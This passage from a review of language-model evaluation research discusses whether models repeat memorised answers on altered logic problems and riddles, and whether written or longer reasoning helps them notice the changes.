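The share of errors that repeat the original answer is a better measure. If a model's errors are unrelated to the original answer, about half of them should still match it, since each altered problem has two wrong answers. Gemma 3 27B scored about 81% on the original FOLIO problems and 23 points lower when the answer changed, so it got about 42% of the altered problems wrong. It repeated the original answer on 27.5% of the altered problems, which is roughly two-thirds of its errors. For Qwen3-4B, the share was a little under half.

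These estimates are rough, because the original scores also cover problems that the researchers didn't alter, and each model made fewer than about 30 errors. They still support Thatikonda and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen had trouble with the altered problems rather than falling back on old answers. Gemma may have favoured the old answers, but its estimate is so little above half that the difference could be due to chance. A model could also repeat an old answer without having memorised the problem, for example by overlooking an edited "not" in a problem it had never seen.

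### Answers with and without written reasoning

If recall produces a quick first answer, writing out the reasoning might help a model detect that the answer doesn't fit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compare "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but their results can't show what the same model would gain from reasoning at greater length, because the scores in each comparison match those of two different models. The scores labeled "ChatGPT", for example, match those of o3 and GPT-4o. The "thinking" version did better in all three comparisons. For ChatGPT, it solved 48 variants that the "non-thinking" version missed, and missed 3 that the other solved. The differences were smaller for Gemini (33 against 18) and Claude (37 against 25).

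Shelat and colleagues compared the same models under different prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on new problems by 4 to 7 points. They think longer reasoning gives early mistakes more chance to spread. A prompt that had the model try four standard methods of construction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 29.3% to 54.0%, but GPT-5.1's only from 20.7% to 24.1%. These problems mainly test how well models handle difficulty, so the results may not apply to recall.

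Thatikonda and colleagues gave models more computing time for reasoning. On the ordering problems, this raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the originals from 84.3% to 93.0%. The share of problems whose answers had switched between right and wrong after three edits fell from 8.4% to zero. This suggests that some instability disappears with longer reasoning. They tested the extra time only on edits that kept the correct answer the same, so it is unknown whether the model would also repeat its old answer less often when an edit changes the correct one.

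Writing out steps can matter a great deal. Among the GPT-2 models tested on edited ProsQA puzzles, the one that wrote out its steps followed most edits, while the one that gave only an answer followed almost none. But researchers had trained each of those models for that one task, and each in a different way. A commercial model that has already learned a famous riddle may write out several steps and still give the answer it remembers, as happened with the ants.

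The most obvious gap is that the riddle study, which tested the newest models in any of these experiments, didn't let them use extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 might recognise the altered riddles if it could think for longer. The study dates from June 2026, and its scores shouldn't be applied to models released since then, because two models that knew the riddles equally well scored 51 points apart.

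Researchers also can't assume that an answer given without written steps comes from memory. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models at different points in their written reasoning and made them answer immediately. With no written reasoning, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 20% of a set of school mathematics problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese. On competition problems, early correct answers were rare. The researchers found some memorisation but conclude that the models also work out some answers internally before writing them down.

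The same method could separate recall from other causes of failure on altered examples. Researchers would interrupt a model at several points as it worked on an altered riddle and record its answer each time. If it first gave the original riddle's answer and later replaced it with the right one, written reasoning would have corrected a remembered answer. If it began with no consistent answer and reached the original riddle's answer only after several steps, quick recall would be a poor explanation. To tell a remembered answer from an easy one, researchers would also need to test the original riddle and a new riddle of similar difficulty.
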